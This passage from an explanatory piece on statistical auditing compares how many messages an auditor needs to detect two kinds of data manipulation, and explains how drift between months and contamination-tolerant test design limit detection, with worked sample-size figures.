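With 1,000 messages, the auditor is about four times as likely to catch A as B, so an attacker would prefer B. With 100,000 messages, the auditor almost always finds B but still misses A more than a third of the time, so the attacker would prefer A.

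Reading more messages reduces the sampling error in the word's share, but it doesn't show whether the remaining difference comes from an attack or an unusual month. The auditor can't catch more than about 64% of type A attacks, however many messages he reads from that month. There is no such limit on catching type B attacks, because the impossible value doesn't drift.

Reporting a single detection sample size would hide this. Without drift, an auditor needs about 3,000 messages to detect A and about 30,000 to detect B, with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. With drift, the auditor still needs 30,000 for B, but no number of messages from one month is enough for A. A comparison should therefore report the share of attacks caught at several sample sizes, not only the size at which the auditor reaches one target.

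An auditor who ignored the drift when setting the threshold for A would get about 12% false alarms with 1,000 messages and 43% with 100,000, instead of the intended 5%.

The allowance for drift has to be accurate too. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a very small increase in the contamination a test must tolerate can multiply the number of samples it needs many times over. Suppose an attack raises a word's share from 50% to 51%, and drift can move the share by up to 0.4 percentage points in either direction, with or without the attack. In the worst case, the auditor has to tell 50.4% from 50.6%, which takes about 680,000 messages instead of the 27,000 needed without drift. With a drift limit of 0.45 points, it takes about 2.7 million. At 0.5 points, the clean and manipulated shares can be identical, so no sample is large enough to distinguish them.

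Underestimating contamination can be even worse. Vallinayagam and colleagues give cases in which a test designed for slightly too little contamination fails completely, with error rates that sum to nearly 1 as the sample grows. The form of the contamination matters less. Tolerating changes that both add and remove data takes at most a constant factor more samples than tolerating twice as much contamination that only adds data.

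An auditor can reduce the effect of drift by collecting data from more periods. If the 100,000 messages came from ten months with independent drift, and attack A were present in all of them, the drift would largely average out and the auditor would catch A almost every time. For slow or widespread changes, the number of separate periods can matter more than the number of messages.
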